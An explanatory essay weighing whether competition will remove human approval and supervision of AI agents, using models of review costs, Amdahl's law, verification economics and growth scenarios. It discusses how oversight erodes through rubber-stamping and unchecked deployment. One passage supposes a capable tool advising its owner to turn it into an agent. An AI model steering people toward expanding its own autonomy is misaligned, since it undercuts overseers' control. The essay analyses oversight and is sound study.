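# Will Market Forces Push AI from Assistance to Full Autonomy?

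## What assistance, supervision and full autonomy mean

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. For most of its history, that meant physical labour and routine calculation. Artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it to work that requires reading and judgement. Companies now sell AI systems, usually called AI agents, with tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. A firm that uses an agent must decide how much of its work a person should check. Checking takes time and money, which raises the question of whether competition will lead to AI systems that act without human approval or to a lasting arrangement with a person in charge.

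Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" still has no standard definition, and they treat autonomy as only one of five dimensions on which systems differ. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process.

A customer writes to an online shop to say that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit an agent, because it depends on exceptions and context that fixed rules handle badly. The shop could use AI to handle the customer's request in four ways.

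- **Assistance.** The system reads the complaint, looks up the order and drafts a recommendation. A clerk decides and sends the money.
- **Human in the loop.** The agent prepares the payment, but no money moves until a clerk approves it.
- **Human on the loop.** The agent pays by itself while a clerk watches the refunds go out and can step in.
- **Full autonomy.** The agent pays and closes the case with nobody approving or watching in real time.

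People can still have a role in a business under full autonomy, where the human is "out of the loop". A manager may write the refund policy, and an auditor may check a sample of cases a month later, after the money has gone out.

Approval before action has a fairly exact meaning in software. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the procedure for developers. When an agent selects an action that the developer has marked as sensitive, such as cancelling an order, the program records an interruption instead of carrying out the action. Once the action is approved or rejected, the same run resumes where it stopped, even if that is much later. However, the documentation allows "a person or policy" to give the approval, and a policy can be software. The order could therefore be cancelled without a human reviewing the decision, even though the feature is called human review.

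*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" more broadly, to cover feedback and data labelling as well as approval. It traces the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the system. The narrow sense, approval before action, matters most for an argument about markets, because every action then has to wait for a person who is paid to approve it.

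Few firms need to use one arrangement for every task. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, suggests a baseline in which agents read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions or deletions need stricter approval. It also describes standing permissions, in which a reviewer approves a pattern of operation once and later operations that fit the pattern go ahead without further review. OpenAI recommends human oversight of large refunds and other high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Under that advice, human review is a stage in deployment, and much of the dispute is about whether that stage ever ends.

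### Scales of automation

Engineers drew finer distinctions than these long before language models existed. In the 1970s, divers were nearing the limits of safe depth and nobody could build a robot able to work alone on the seabed, so the practical option was to divide control of a remote vehicle between an operator and a computer. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described the possible divisions on a ten-level scale, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides and acts without regard to the operator. The middle levels matter most for the refund clerk. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level six, the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. If the clerk doesn't respond, the computer therefore withholds the refund at level five but issues it at level six.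 At level seven, the computer acts and then reports what it did.

A single scale from manual to automatic doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The shop's system might collect the order record and the photograph of the kettle without help, estimate whether the claim is genuine, and leave the decision to a clerk, whose click triggers an automatic payment. Or the shop could automate the decision and leave a person to pack the replacement. People do part of the work in both cases, but a person controls the outcome only in the first.

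Partial automation, in which the machine does part of a task and people do the rest, differs from human approval because a firm can keep a large staff without letting any of them overrule the machine. The staff's work may also change. Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously readers had taken the levels. Critics object that a one-dimensional scale can represent only cases in which more automation means less human control. Even so, carmakers and regulators still use a scale of driving levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own AI agents by risk, cites the 1978 and 2000 scales before adopting a newer one.

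The newer scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), classifies agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when the agent meets specified risks or needs a go-ahead, and an observer monitors. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* describes the observer level as full autonomy, even though a person may be watching throughout. If that person can step in, the arrangement is called "human on the loop".

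### Three things that "more autonomy" can mean

Reports that agents are becoming more autonomous may refer to agents taking a wider range of actions, running longer without human contact, or working in larger numbers under each supervisor. These changes often happen together, but a firm may have good reason to allow one and refuse another.

An agent's range is what it can do. Feng and colleagues call this agency and reserve "autonomy" for the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask for its user's views is the reverse. In the shop, permission to refund $2,000 instead of $50 widens the agent's range even if a clerk still approves every payment.

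Length of run is how long an agent works before its next contact with a person. It differs from the time horizon, a measure associated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the two. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Anthropic's coding product, only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. The five hours describe how hard the task is for a person, in a test with no human interaction, while the 42 minutes describe how long the software ran before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. A faster model could therefore take on harder work and run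 for less time.

The number of agents per supervisor, the staffing ratio, has the most direct bearing on wages. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, worked out how it depends on length of run. They thought robots that needed no human intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal" and wanted to know how far a robot could stretch one person's attention. Let NT be the time for which a person can neglect a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and IE the effort, roughly the time, of each interaction needed to set it going again. The robot then takes up a fraction IE / (IE + NT) of the person's time. The inverse of that fraction is the number of robots the person can run, which they call fan-out:

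fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose an AI support agent works for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of a clerk's attention. One clerk can supervise ten such agents. If each agent can work for 36 minutes before needing help, the clerk can supervise 19. The clerk can also supervise 19 if each agent still works for 18 minutes but needs only one minute of help. A clearer interface that halves the clerk's time may therefore save as much labour as a better model that works twice as long.

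The formula overestimates how many robots one operator can handle. Olsen and Goodrich themselves warned that interaction effort grows with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember the state of each one. An operator who doubts the robot will also intervene before it needs help. Later research found that the common fan-out models overestimate how many machines people manage in practice. A designer can also improve the measure without improving anything else, by slowing the robot down to lengthen its neglect time.

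### When a reviewer is worth the cost

Market pressure here means the money or customers a firm can expect to gain or lose by changing the amount of human checking. A rival creates this pressure when it issues refunds in seconds or cuts prices because it employs fewer clerks. A manager's taste for new technology does not count. The pressure can also favour keeping the clerk, if customers will pay to deal with a person or an insurer charges more for payments that nobody checks. Liability for damages counts as market pressure because it raises the cost of an error to the firm, but a ban on unapproved payments does not, because it removes the option however much money it would save.

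An arrangement is an equilibrium if no firm gains by leaving it, and a stable equilibrium if this stays true after moderate falls in the price of automation. A shop that keeps its clerks only because software costs slightly more is in equilibrium this year but may not be next year. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stable equilibrium when it says that partial automation is often the long-run, cost-minimising outcome. In the paper's model, people do the work that the machine cannot do cheaply, which may or may not include approving what the machine does.

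For approval itself, simple arithmetic gives a break-even condition. Suppose that an agent makes an error in a share p of its actions, and that each uncaught error costs the firm L. With no review, the expected loss per action is p × L. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors in time, the detection rate, reduces the loss to p × (1 − d) × L. Review therefore saves p × d × L per action. Against this stand the reviewer's cost, c, and the cost of delay, k. Review pays while

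p × d × L > c + k

In a hypothetical example, reviewing an AI agent's action costs a firm $5, made up of $4 for the reviewer and $1 for the delay. The agent errs in 2% of actions, each error loses $500, and the reviewer catches 70% of errors. Review saves an average of $7 per action, so the firm keeps it. If a better model halves the error rate to 1%, review saves only $3.50 and the firm drops it. The switch comes at an error rate of about 1.4%. A second agent pays suppliers, errs once in a thousand payments and loses $50,000 each time. With the same review cost and detection rate, review saves $35 per payment, so the firm keeps it even though this agent errs a tenth as often as the one it stopped reviewing.

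The price of the agent does not appear in the condition because the firm pays for the agent with or without a reviewer. Cheaper agents may replace clerks who handled refunds, but a lower price alone does not remove the person who approves them. The firm has reason to remove that person if the agent makes fewer errors, delays cost more or the reviewer catches a smaller share of errors. In the $500 case with 2% errors, review costs more than it saves once the detection rate falls below 50%, and there are reasons to expect detection to fall when people watch a machine that is usually right.

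Companies may keep a human on the loop even where they stop requiring approval of each payment. If one clerk watches ten agents, each with a 1% error rate, and payments go out without waiting, the cost per refund falls from $5 to 40 cents. The clerk then needs to catch only 8% of the errors in time to be worth the wage.

The condition leaves out the valid refunds that an overcautious reviewer blocks and the cost of correcting the errors a reviewer catches, both of which count against review. More seriously, L includes only the firm's losses. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund and the customer gives up, the shop may lose nothing and so have no financial reason to pay a reviewer.

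Some people think competition will remove humans from the process. They expect errors to become rarer and delay more costly until firms that insist on human approval lose to firms that do not. This argument is familiar from an older debate over whether AI should remain a tool that only gives advice. Others think partial automation will last because the final gains in accuracy often cost more than the labour they would save, so firms do best to leave part of the work to people. A third group looks to law and public choice, and holds that societies and developers can decide how far machines act alone. Feng and colleagues similarly treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability.

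## The case that competition removes the human

Much of this argument comes from a debate about how to keep very advanced AI harmless. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He criticised the institute, a charity that worked on the problem, for assuming that such a system would be an agent. He thought it could be a tool, like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver then follows that route or asks for another.

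Karnofsky described tools and agents as software that works in two steps. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write a version that only advises. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this, and that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI. Developers can now separate the steps much as he described, by making an AI agent pause for approval before any sensitive action, but firms may not keep paying for that pause.

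Some people had already told Karnofsky that teams would build agents anyway, to gain power and outrun their rivals. He replied that this would mean ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He also accepted that developers might let a tool skip particular human reviews, such as reviews of its proposals to collect more data, once those steps were clearly working as intended. This concession matters more than the remark about greed, because it describes how human approval could disappear one step at a time without anyone behaving recklessly.

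### People pay for results

Gwern, an independent writer on AI, answered in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users will not be content with advice. The "want" in the title is figurative and means that the owners of tools will have reasons to turn them into agents. Directions help a driver arrive and stock tips help an investor profit, but someone has to spend time acting on them. An agent that does the whole job saves that time, so Gwern expects users to prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse". If some firms gain by using agents, even firms that do not share this preference have to compete with them.

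A blog post with a similar title, *Tools want to become agents*, makes a different argument. Someone who asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal may get the answer "turn me into an agent", since the AI is its owner's most effective resource. That would be a danger even for an owner with no rivals. In a comment closer to the market argument, a reader asks how to stop people from turning a tool into an agent through small steps that each look sensible at the time.

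### How a human step limits speed

Human approval also slows the work down, and Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to show how much. Let one cycle of work, such as preparing and approving a refund, take one unit of time. A person takes up a share h of it and the machine takes up the rest, 1 − h. If a better machine works s times as fast, its part shrinks to (1 − h)/s, while the person's part stays at h. The speed-up of the whole cycle is the old time divided by the new:

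S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose the person takes 10% of the cycle. A machine ten times as fast shortens the cycle from 1 to 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, so the firm gets about 5.3 times the output. Even if the machine took no time, the person's 0.1 would remain, so output could rise at most tenfold. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, so the algorithm can never run more than twice as fast. Gwern thinks this is why firms such as Knight Capital, whose trading software ran up heavy losses, kept so few people in a position to intervene.

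The formula also implies that the pressure should grow as machines improve, because the person in this table always needs a tenth of the original cycle.

| Speed of the machine | Output with the person | Person's share of the new cycle | Further gain from removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times as fast | 5.3 | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 100 times as fast | 9.2 | 92% | 12 times |

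A firm with the original machine would increase its output by about 11% by dropping the approval step, which may not be worth the risk. If the machine were a hundred times as fast and the reviewer worked at the same speed as before, dropping the step would multiply the firm's output by 12.

However, Amdahl's law applies to the time that one piece of work takes, and a firm can process many pieces at once. Ten clerks can approve ten times as many refunds as one. The constraint is then the clerks' wages, which the break-even condition for review already counts. More clerks don't help a trader whose opportunity lasts a millisecond, or an agent that must finish each of a hundred steps before it starts the next. In those cases the delay can cost more than the reviewer saves. For a refund that a customer expects within a week, the delay costs almost nothing. A firm can also shrink h without removing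 anyone, for instance by having a manager approve a plan instead of every step in it.

A system can grow faster than an organisation can hire people to oversee it. Gwern's example is the American drone programme, which expanded so fast that the Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee the aircraft. Gwern also saw signs that operational pressure was leading the overseers to rubber-stamp decisions. An organisation in that position may still formally require human approval while each approval gets less attention.

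### Cheaper agents and worse decisions

Gwern expects some firms to replace people with an AI that is inferior in many respects, so long as it is much cheaper or faster. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give a similar reason why consumers might do the same, using agents that search, negotiate and buy on their behalf. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the cost of using markets does much to shape how people organise business. Buyers and sellers have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Much of that cost is human labour, which agents may be able to do for very little.

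People use a shopping agent only for the result and the effort it saves, so they may accept a decision slightly worse than their own. Suppose a buyer values her time at $30 an hour. In two hours of searching, she would find a grill worth $40 more to her than the one an agent would pick, and the agent costs $1. Using the agent saves $60 of her time and loses her $41, so she comes out $19 ahead. If she spent an hour checking the agent's choice and recovered only half of the $40, she would use $30 of her time to gain $20, so she does better to let the agent buy the grill unchecked.

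The result depends on the stakes. If the same two hours could prevent a $40,000 mistake on a house, they would be well worth spending. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to be adopted early in property and job markets, where people already hire intermediaries, but they think some decisions are easier to hand over than others. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the schools to the layout, and can't easily list them all for an agent. A good agent therefore has to learn when to act and when to defer to the person it works for, a skill it wouldn't need if people always wanted full autonomy.

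Agents will also do work that nobody would otherwise have attempted, such as watching a market for months in case a better offer appears. Because this work never had a human reviewer, autonomous activity could grow quickly even if every existing approval step survived. Shahidi and colleagues add that using agents may make sense for each user and still leave everyone worse off, for example through congestion. If every job seeker's agent applies for every vacancy, employers have more to read and applicants are no more likely to get a job.

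### Acting in order to learn

Gwern puts even more weight on a claim about intelligence, which is that an agent can go and get the data it needs to learn, while a tool learns from whatever data people give it. An image classifier trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will tend to call everything a dog. If it can request more pictures of cats, it will learn faster from fewer pictures. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, found positions that the records did not contain, and went from the level of a professional to well beyond any human player. For some skills, passive learning barely works. A record of random robot-arm movements might not contain a single successful grip, so a system that only studied the record would have no success to learn from.

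Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so it should match a tool where action is useless and beat it where action helps. As Gwern says, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting. That is a large assumption when a firm's money is at risk. An agent with permission to pay refunds can also pay the wrong ones, so a shop might reasonably prefer a system without that permission.

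The examples support a narrower conclusion than the one Gwern draws. AlphaGo practiced in a simulated game, where bad moves did no harm, and a classifier can ask for photographs of cats without spending anyone's money. A developer could train a system through trial and error and then sell it as a source of advice. The claim about learning is therefore a good reason to expect developers to train AI systems by letting them act, but a weaker reason to expect firms to stop requiring approval for what the finished systems do. The argument would be stronger if agents learned mainly from live work, because they couldn't observe the results of blocked actions. Even then, they could learn from a reviewer's explanation for rejecting an action.

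### When checking costs more than doing

Mistakes are the obvious reason to keep a reviewer. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms will often stop checking even where mistakes are serious, because doing the work will become cheap and checking it will not. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Their model sets two costs against each other. The cost to automate a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase:

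cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

The cost to verify the result depends on people:

cost to verify = reviewer's wage × time until errors show / reviewer's experience

Some errors take much longer to show than others. A compiler reports some coding errors in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to become apparent, and someone is responsible for it the whole time. Experience helps because experts can often foresee how a decision will turn out, but they charge more. If wages rise faster with experience than reviewing speed does, hiring better reviewers makes each check more expensive.

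Computing power appears only in the first equation, and the rest of the argument follows from that. Firms automate a task when a machine can do it for less than the human wage, and they verify the result when checking costs less than they are willing to spend on it. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that pass both tests the "Safe Industrial Zone". Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall in the "Runaway Risk Zone". People keep the tasks that machines still can't do cheaply.

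A hypothetical example shows how the risky zone grows. Suppose machines can cheaply do 40% of all tasks, and firms can afford to verify half of all tasks, spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest. Firms can then automate 20% of tasks with verification and another 20% without. In the simplified version of the model, doubling computing power doubles the share that machines can cheaply do, to 80%. Firms can still afford to verify only half of all tasks, so the unverified part rises to 40% of the total.

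Catalini and colleagues think many firms won't leave those tasks to people, because a firm that deploys an unchecked agent keeps all the savings and bears only part of the harm. In their model, each firm chooses the checking budget that minimises the sum of its checking costs and expected liability. As the liability approaches zero, the budget shrinks to the minimum.

The break-even condition for review gives the same result. In the earlier example of an agent that pays suppliers, review cost $5 per payment and prevented $35 of damage. If the firm pays for all the damage, it keeps the reviewer. If it pays for only a tenth, review saves the firm just $3.50, so it drops the reviewer. For each payment, the firm is then $1.50 better off and society is $30 worse off.

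Competition makes the problem worse when buyers can't see whether anyone has checked the work. One of the paper's examples is a program that passes every functional test but contains a hidden vulnerability. A supplier who pays an expert to look for such faults has to charge more for what appears to be the same product. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect what economists call a "lemons market", in which bad products drive out good ones because buyers can't tell them apart. They apply similar reasoning to states, each of which fears falling behind its rivals more than it fears a distant accident.

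#### Two ways in which oversight erodes

In the model, human oversight also weakens over time. People learn to judge work by doing it, often as juniors on routine tasks, which are the first that firms automate. In the simplified model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate, so in the long run it is proportional to the time people spend practising. If automation halves that time and nothing replaces it, experience eventually halves too, and verification costs twice as much at the same wage.

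Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI mostly replaced work instead of assisting with it. This is evidence of a shortage of junior jobs, but it will take years to learn whether that leads to a shortage of competent reviewers. Simulated practice might train some reviewers.

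Experts also help to train their replacements. A lawyer who corrects an agent's contract leaves a record of what was wrong and how to fix it, which the firm can use to improve the agent. The lawyer is paid for the corrections, but they make the same work cheaper to automate later. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Refusing wouldn't help much, since another lawyer would probably sell similar knowledge. An agent that learns from the corrections does make fewer errors, so there is less reason to review it. The danger is that it learns the common cases but remains unreliable in rare ones, and that the people who could have spotted the difference have already left.

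#### What the model leaves open

Catalini and colleagues have not fitted their model to data. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and they assume that people do less routine work as machines become able to do more. Their most important assumption is that computing power doesn't make reliable checking cheaper. They expect firms to try to make it cheaper by having AI check AI, but they assume that the checker will miss the same errors as the system it checks. If it doesn't, the gap between doing and checking could narrow.

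Catalini and colleagues expect a "sandwich" in which people set the goals, machines do the work, and people verify the results and accept liability for them. Experts would stay where failure is expensive for the firm, as in health care and finance, but they would check samples instead of everything. For most individual actions, this amounts to full autonomy. Catalini and colleagues also think a society can keep more oversight than the market would provide, through stricter liability and better monitoring tools.

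### How much growth is at stake

If confining AI to advice costs an economy very little, the pressure to abandon the restriction may be weak. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, tried to estimate the cost for RAND, an American research organisation. The report compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive, and their discoveries raise output. In "Agent World", AI systems are also workers and researchers in their own right, and firms can make more of them by buying more computing power. The difference shows in the formulas for output, Y:

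Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωN))^(1−α)

Here K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of human workers that one agent can replace. The exponent α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, is the weight of capital in production. The supply of labour can grow only as fast as the population in Tool World, but in Agent World it can grow as fast as firms can build and run agents.

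Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of values. Tool World grew by 2.0% a year on average, slightly faster than the 1.8% for an economy without AI, while Agent World grew by 5.8%. The gap between the two averaged 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times as large on average.

A few explosive runs pull that last figure up. A gap of 2.6 points a year, compounded over 20 years, makes an economy only about two-thirds larger. That is a better guide to a typical run, and it is still a very large difference. The tool economy grew faster in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 points a year. In those runs the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

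Agents usually win, which Sytsma acknowledges is unsurprising because the model defines Tool World as an economy held back by its human population. The model also assumes that every agent is safe, is at least as productive as an average worker, and can replace people perfectly. The result depends most on how many agents a unit of computing power can support, an input Sytsma classes as "highly speculative". Studies of existing AI more often find that it complements human labour, which fits Tool World better.

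Even if the estimate is right, it does not measure the pressure on a firm. Much of the extra growth comes from discoveries that benefit the whole economy, and the firm that deploys the agents may capture little of it. A firm can also profit from dropping a reviewer when the economy as a whole loses. The model does not compare agents that need approval with agents that don't. Even if all agents had to wait for a manager to approve their important actions, the economy would not be Tool World, because the agents would still add to the supply of labour. The figures are more relevant to a government considering a ban on agents, and on that question the report is less one-sided than its headline numbers. Sytsma calculates that staying with tools until 2045 would be justified if benefits such as greater safety were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, and calls this threshold "relatively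 modest" given what a catastrophe could cost.

### Which premises need testing

The arithmetic showing that human review limits how much AI can speed up work is sound, but its inputs vary by industry. Amdahl's law gives a firm a reason to remove people only if waiting for them costs money. Researchers can test whether it does by measuring what firms gain from acting a minute or a day sooner. If customers pay no more for an instant decision than for one made by the evening, the pressure to remove people has to come from wages instead.

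Gwern also assumes that as machines improve, human reviewers contribute less, until the reviewers spoil more decisions than they correct. Gwern supports this with the examples of teams of chess players and computers, in which the people eventually weakened the team, and drivers who lose their skills by following a computer's directions. But chess programs had become far stronger than any human player, and an agent that handles insurance claims may not have the same advantage over an experienced clerk. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch and how many they introduce in a particular job would show whether the assumption holds there.

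The case made by Catalini and colleagues depends on whether checking stays expensive and who pays when no one checks. Evidence that software can reliably find other software's errors would weaken it, as would evidence that courts, insurers or disappointed customers make firms pay for most of the harm their agents do. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, and claims only that the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

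Agents could outcompete tools and still run under human supervision. A person who monitors agents without approving each action doesn't hold up the work, so Amdahl's law gives no reason to remove that person. Someone who supervises twenty agents also adds little to the cost of each action. Competition therefore pushes much harder against approval of every action than against supervision. Those who argue that it leads to full autonomy must also show that a supervisor of fast, numerous agents would catch too few errors in time to justify even that small cost.

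## The case that partial automation lasts

A firm that wants to cut costs may choose to automate only part of its work. Li and colleagues, most of them at MIT or IBM, treat accuracy as something a firm has to buy. Scaling laws describe how AI systems improve predictably, but with diminishing returns, as developers add data, training and model size. Raising accuracy from good to nearly perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than raising it from poor to good. Once another dollar spent on accuracy saves less than a dollar in wages, the firm does best to stop and pay people to do the remaining work.

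### The firm's choice of accuracy

Suppose a task costs a firm W in wages. A share δ of the work is of a kind that AI could do, such as inspecting images. A system with accuracy a takes over a fraction r(a) of that share and costs κ(a) to build and run. In condensed form, the firm picks the accuracy that minimises

cost = (1 − δ × r(a)) × W + κ(a)

or it buys no system and pays W. If it buys one, it keeps improving the system until

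δ × W × r′(a) = κ′(a)

The left side is the extra wages that slightly higher accuracy would save, and the right side is the cost of that accuracy. If the saving still exceeds the cost when r reaches 1, the firm automates the whole share. If the two are equal at a lower r, people keep part of the work.

A hypothetical factory spends $200,000 a year on wages for visual inspection. One system would do 80% of the work for $40,000 a year, and another would do all of it for $120,000. With the cheaper system, the factory would still pay $40,000 in wages, for a total of $80,000. That is $40,000 less than full automation would cost, so the factory keeps people for a fifth of the work.

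To apply the model, Li and colleagues need to know how much labour a given accuracy saves. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a worker has to sort an image into one of several classes, and each class has probability p, the entropy of the task is

H = −Σ p × ln p

For two equally likely classes this is ln 2, or about 0.69. For 500 it is ln 500, or about 6.21. Let A be the uncertainty that remains after the AI has done its part, and R the uncertainty that remains when a typical human worker has finished. The AI then saves this fraction of the labour, up to a maximum of 1:

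r = (H − A) / (H − R)

Suppose a biologist who makes no errors, so that R is zero, must identify the animal in a photograph from 500 equally likely species. Software that narrows these to five equally likely species reduces the uncertainty from ln 500, about 6.21, to ln 5, about 1.61. By this measure, the software has done 74% of the task.

The measure assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person resolves. Li and colleagues cite the Hick–Hyman law, an old finding that reaction time rises linearly with the entropy of a choice. But a biologist may rule out 495 species at a glance and spend the afternoon on the last five. If most work is like that, the model overstates the appeal of partial automation, because most of the time saved comes only with the last gains in accuracy.

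Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of classes, then fitted a scaling law to the results to estimate the resources needed for a given accuracy. On a two-class task, the law implies that a small system replaces about 80% of the labour, and a medium system, with four times the data and 100 times the training computation, replaces 91%. On a 500-class task, moving from the small system to the medium one raises the share from 35% to 75%, which still leaves a quarter of the work to people.

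### When many firms share one system

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations, drawn from a US Department of Labor database. They asked 3,778 people how often workers make mistakes at these tasks, and collected about ten answers per task. They call the respondents domain experts, but recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked only for two years of work experience and familiarity with the occupation. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first estimated each task's complexity, and five researchers then reviewed the estimates.

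For firms that build systems only for themselves, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. The other 89% is not worth automating because few firms employ enough people on one task to cover the fixed cost of a system. In the model, more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing.

The result reverses when firms share a system. If one supplier serves a whole industry group, the share of pay worth automating jumps to 96.7%. If one supplier serves the whole economy, the share is 99.6%, including 95.8 percentage points from full automation. In the factory example, if 20 factories split the cost of either system, each pays $2,000 for the cheaper one plus $40,000 in wages, or $6,000 for the better one and no wages. All 20 choose full automation because they share its cost, even though the technology and its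 total price haven't changed.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. Li and colleagues call the economy-wide case an upper bound, but they regard sharing within an industry as realistic in the near term, and they note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell general models at a price per use. Suppliers gain by spreading their fixed costs over more customers, so the model points towards near-complete automation wherever firms need the same task done. Li and colleagues concede in a footnote that very large models would fully automate tasks of reasonable complexity, but they exclude such models because their subject is systems tuned to a single task.

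People keep more of the work where tasks are complex and few workers do them. If industry groups shared systems, the model predicts that nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners would be automated. That work takes up about 24% of their time and requires distinguishing few classes. Screeners would still keep most of their job, because the rest of it isn't visual. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on two visual tasks with 250 or more classes each. The model predicts that less than half of that work would be automated, and neither task fully. Even with economy-wide sharing, the visual work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of all American pay. Li and colleagues expect the same logic to hold for language models, which can do a much wider range of work, but they have not made estimates for them.

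### Leftover work is not approval

Suppose an online shop's agent settles 900 of 1,000 refund claims and passes a clerk the 100 in which its confidence is lowest. This partial automation could last for decades, but nobody approves or watches the other 900 payments. Li and colleagues sometimes call the human share "oversight", but their equations don't include any human check of the machine's output.

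Research that they cite supports the same division of work. Agarwal and co-authors found it best to let predictive software decide the cases in which it is confident and to give people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the software's prediction added little, partly because they made less effort when the prediction looked confident. A firm that follows this advice keeps its experts busy but removes them from most decisions. Whether anyone also approves the software's decisions depends on the break-even condition for review.

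### Why long tasks become expensive

A second cost argument gives people a more direct role in checking. It starts from the fact that an agent can fail at any point in a long task. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that METR's data fitted a simple rule, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If T is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

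P = (1/2)^(t/T)

An agent that starts again after each failure needs 1/P attempts on average. Count the cost of running it for one horizon as one unit. The expected cost of a success is then

cost = (t/T) × 2^(t/T)

The cost of having an AI agent complete a task without intermediate checks grows exponentially with the task's length, while a person's wages grow only in proportion to it. The firm can avoid most of this growth by splitting the task into parts and checking each one before the agent continues.

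| Length of task, in time horizons | Chance of success in one run | Cost as a single run | Cost in parts of one horizon, before checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 64 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 2,048 | 16 |

A task four horizons long needs an average of 16 attempts at 4 units each, or 64 units. If the task is split into four parts, each part needs an average of two attempts at 1 unit each, for a total of 8 units plus the cost of checking. Four checks are enough if failed attempts are obvious, because someone only has to confirm the parts that look finished. If someone has to inspect every attempt, the average rises to eight checks. Even then, attempting the whole task at once is cheaper only if a check costs more than seven times as much as the attempt it inspects.

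The calculation assumes that the agent finishes each run before anyone discovers the failure. If the firm could stop a run as soon as it went wrong, the single-run cost would fall from 64 units to about 22. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time. Finally, it assumes that the task divides into parts that someone can judge separately, which is easier for a computer program than for a negotiation.

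The calculation also assumes that checks are perfect. If the reviewer catches only 80% of faulty parts, about one in six of the parts that pass will be faulty, and all four parts will be sound only 48% of the time. Dividing the work therefore helps much less when checks are poor.

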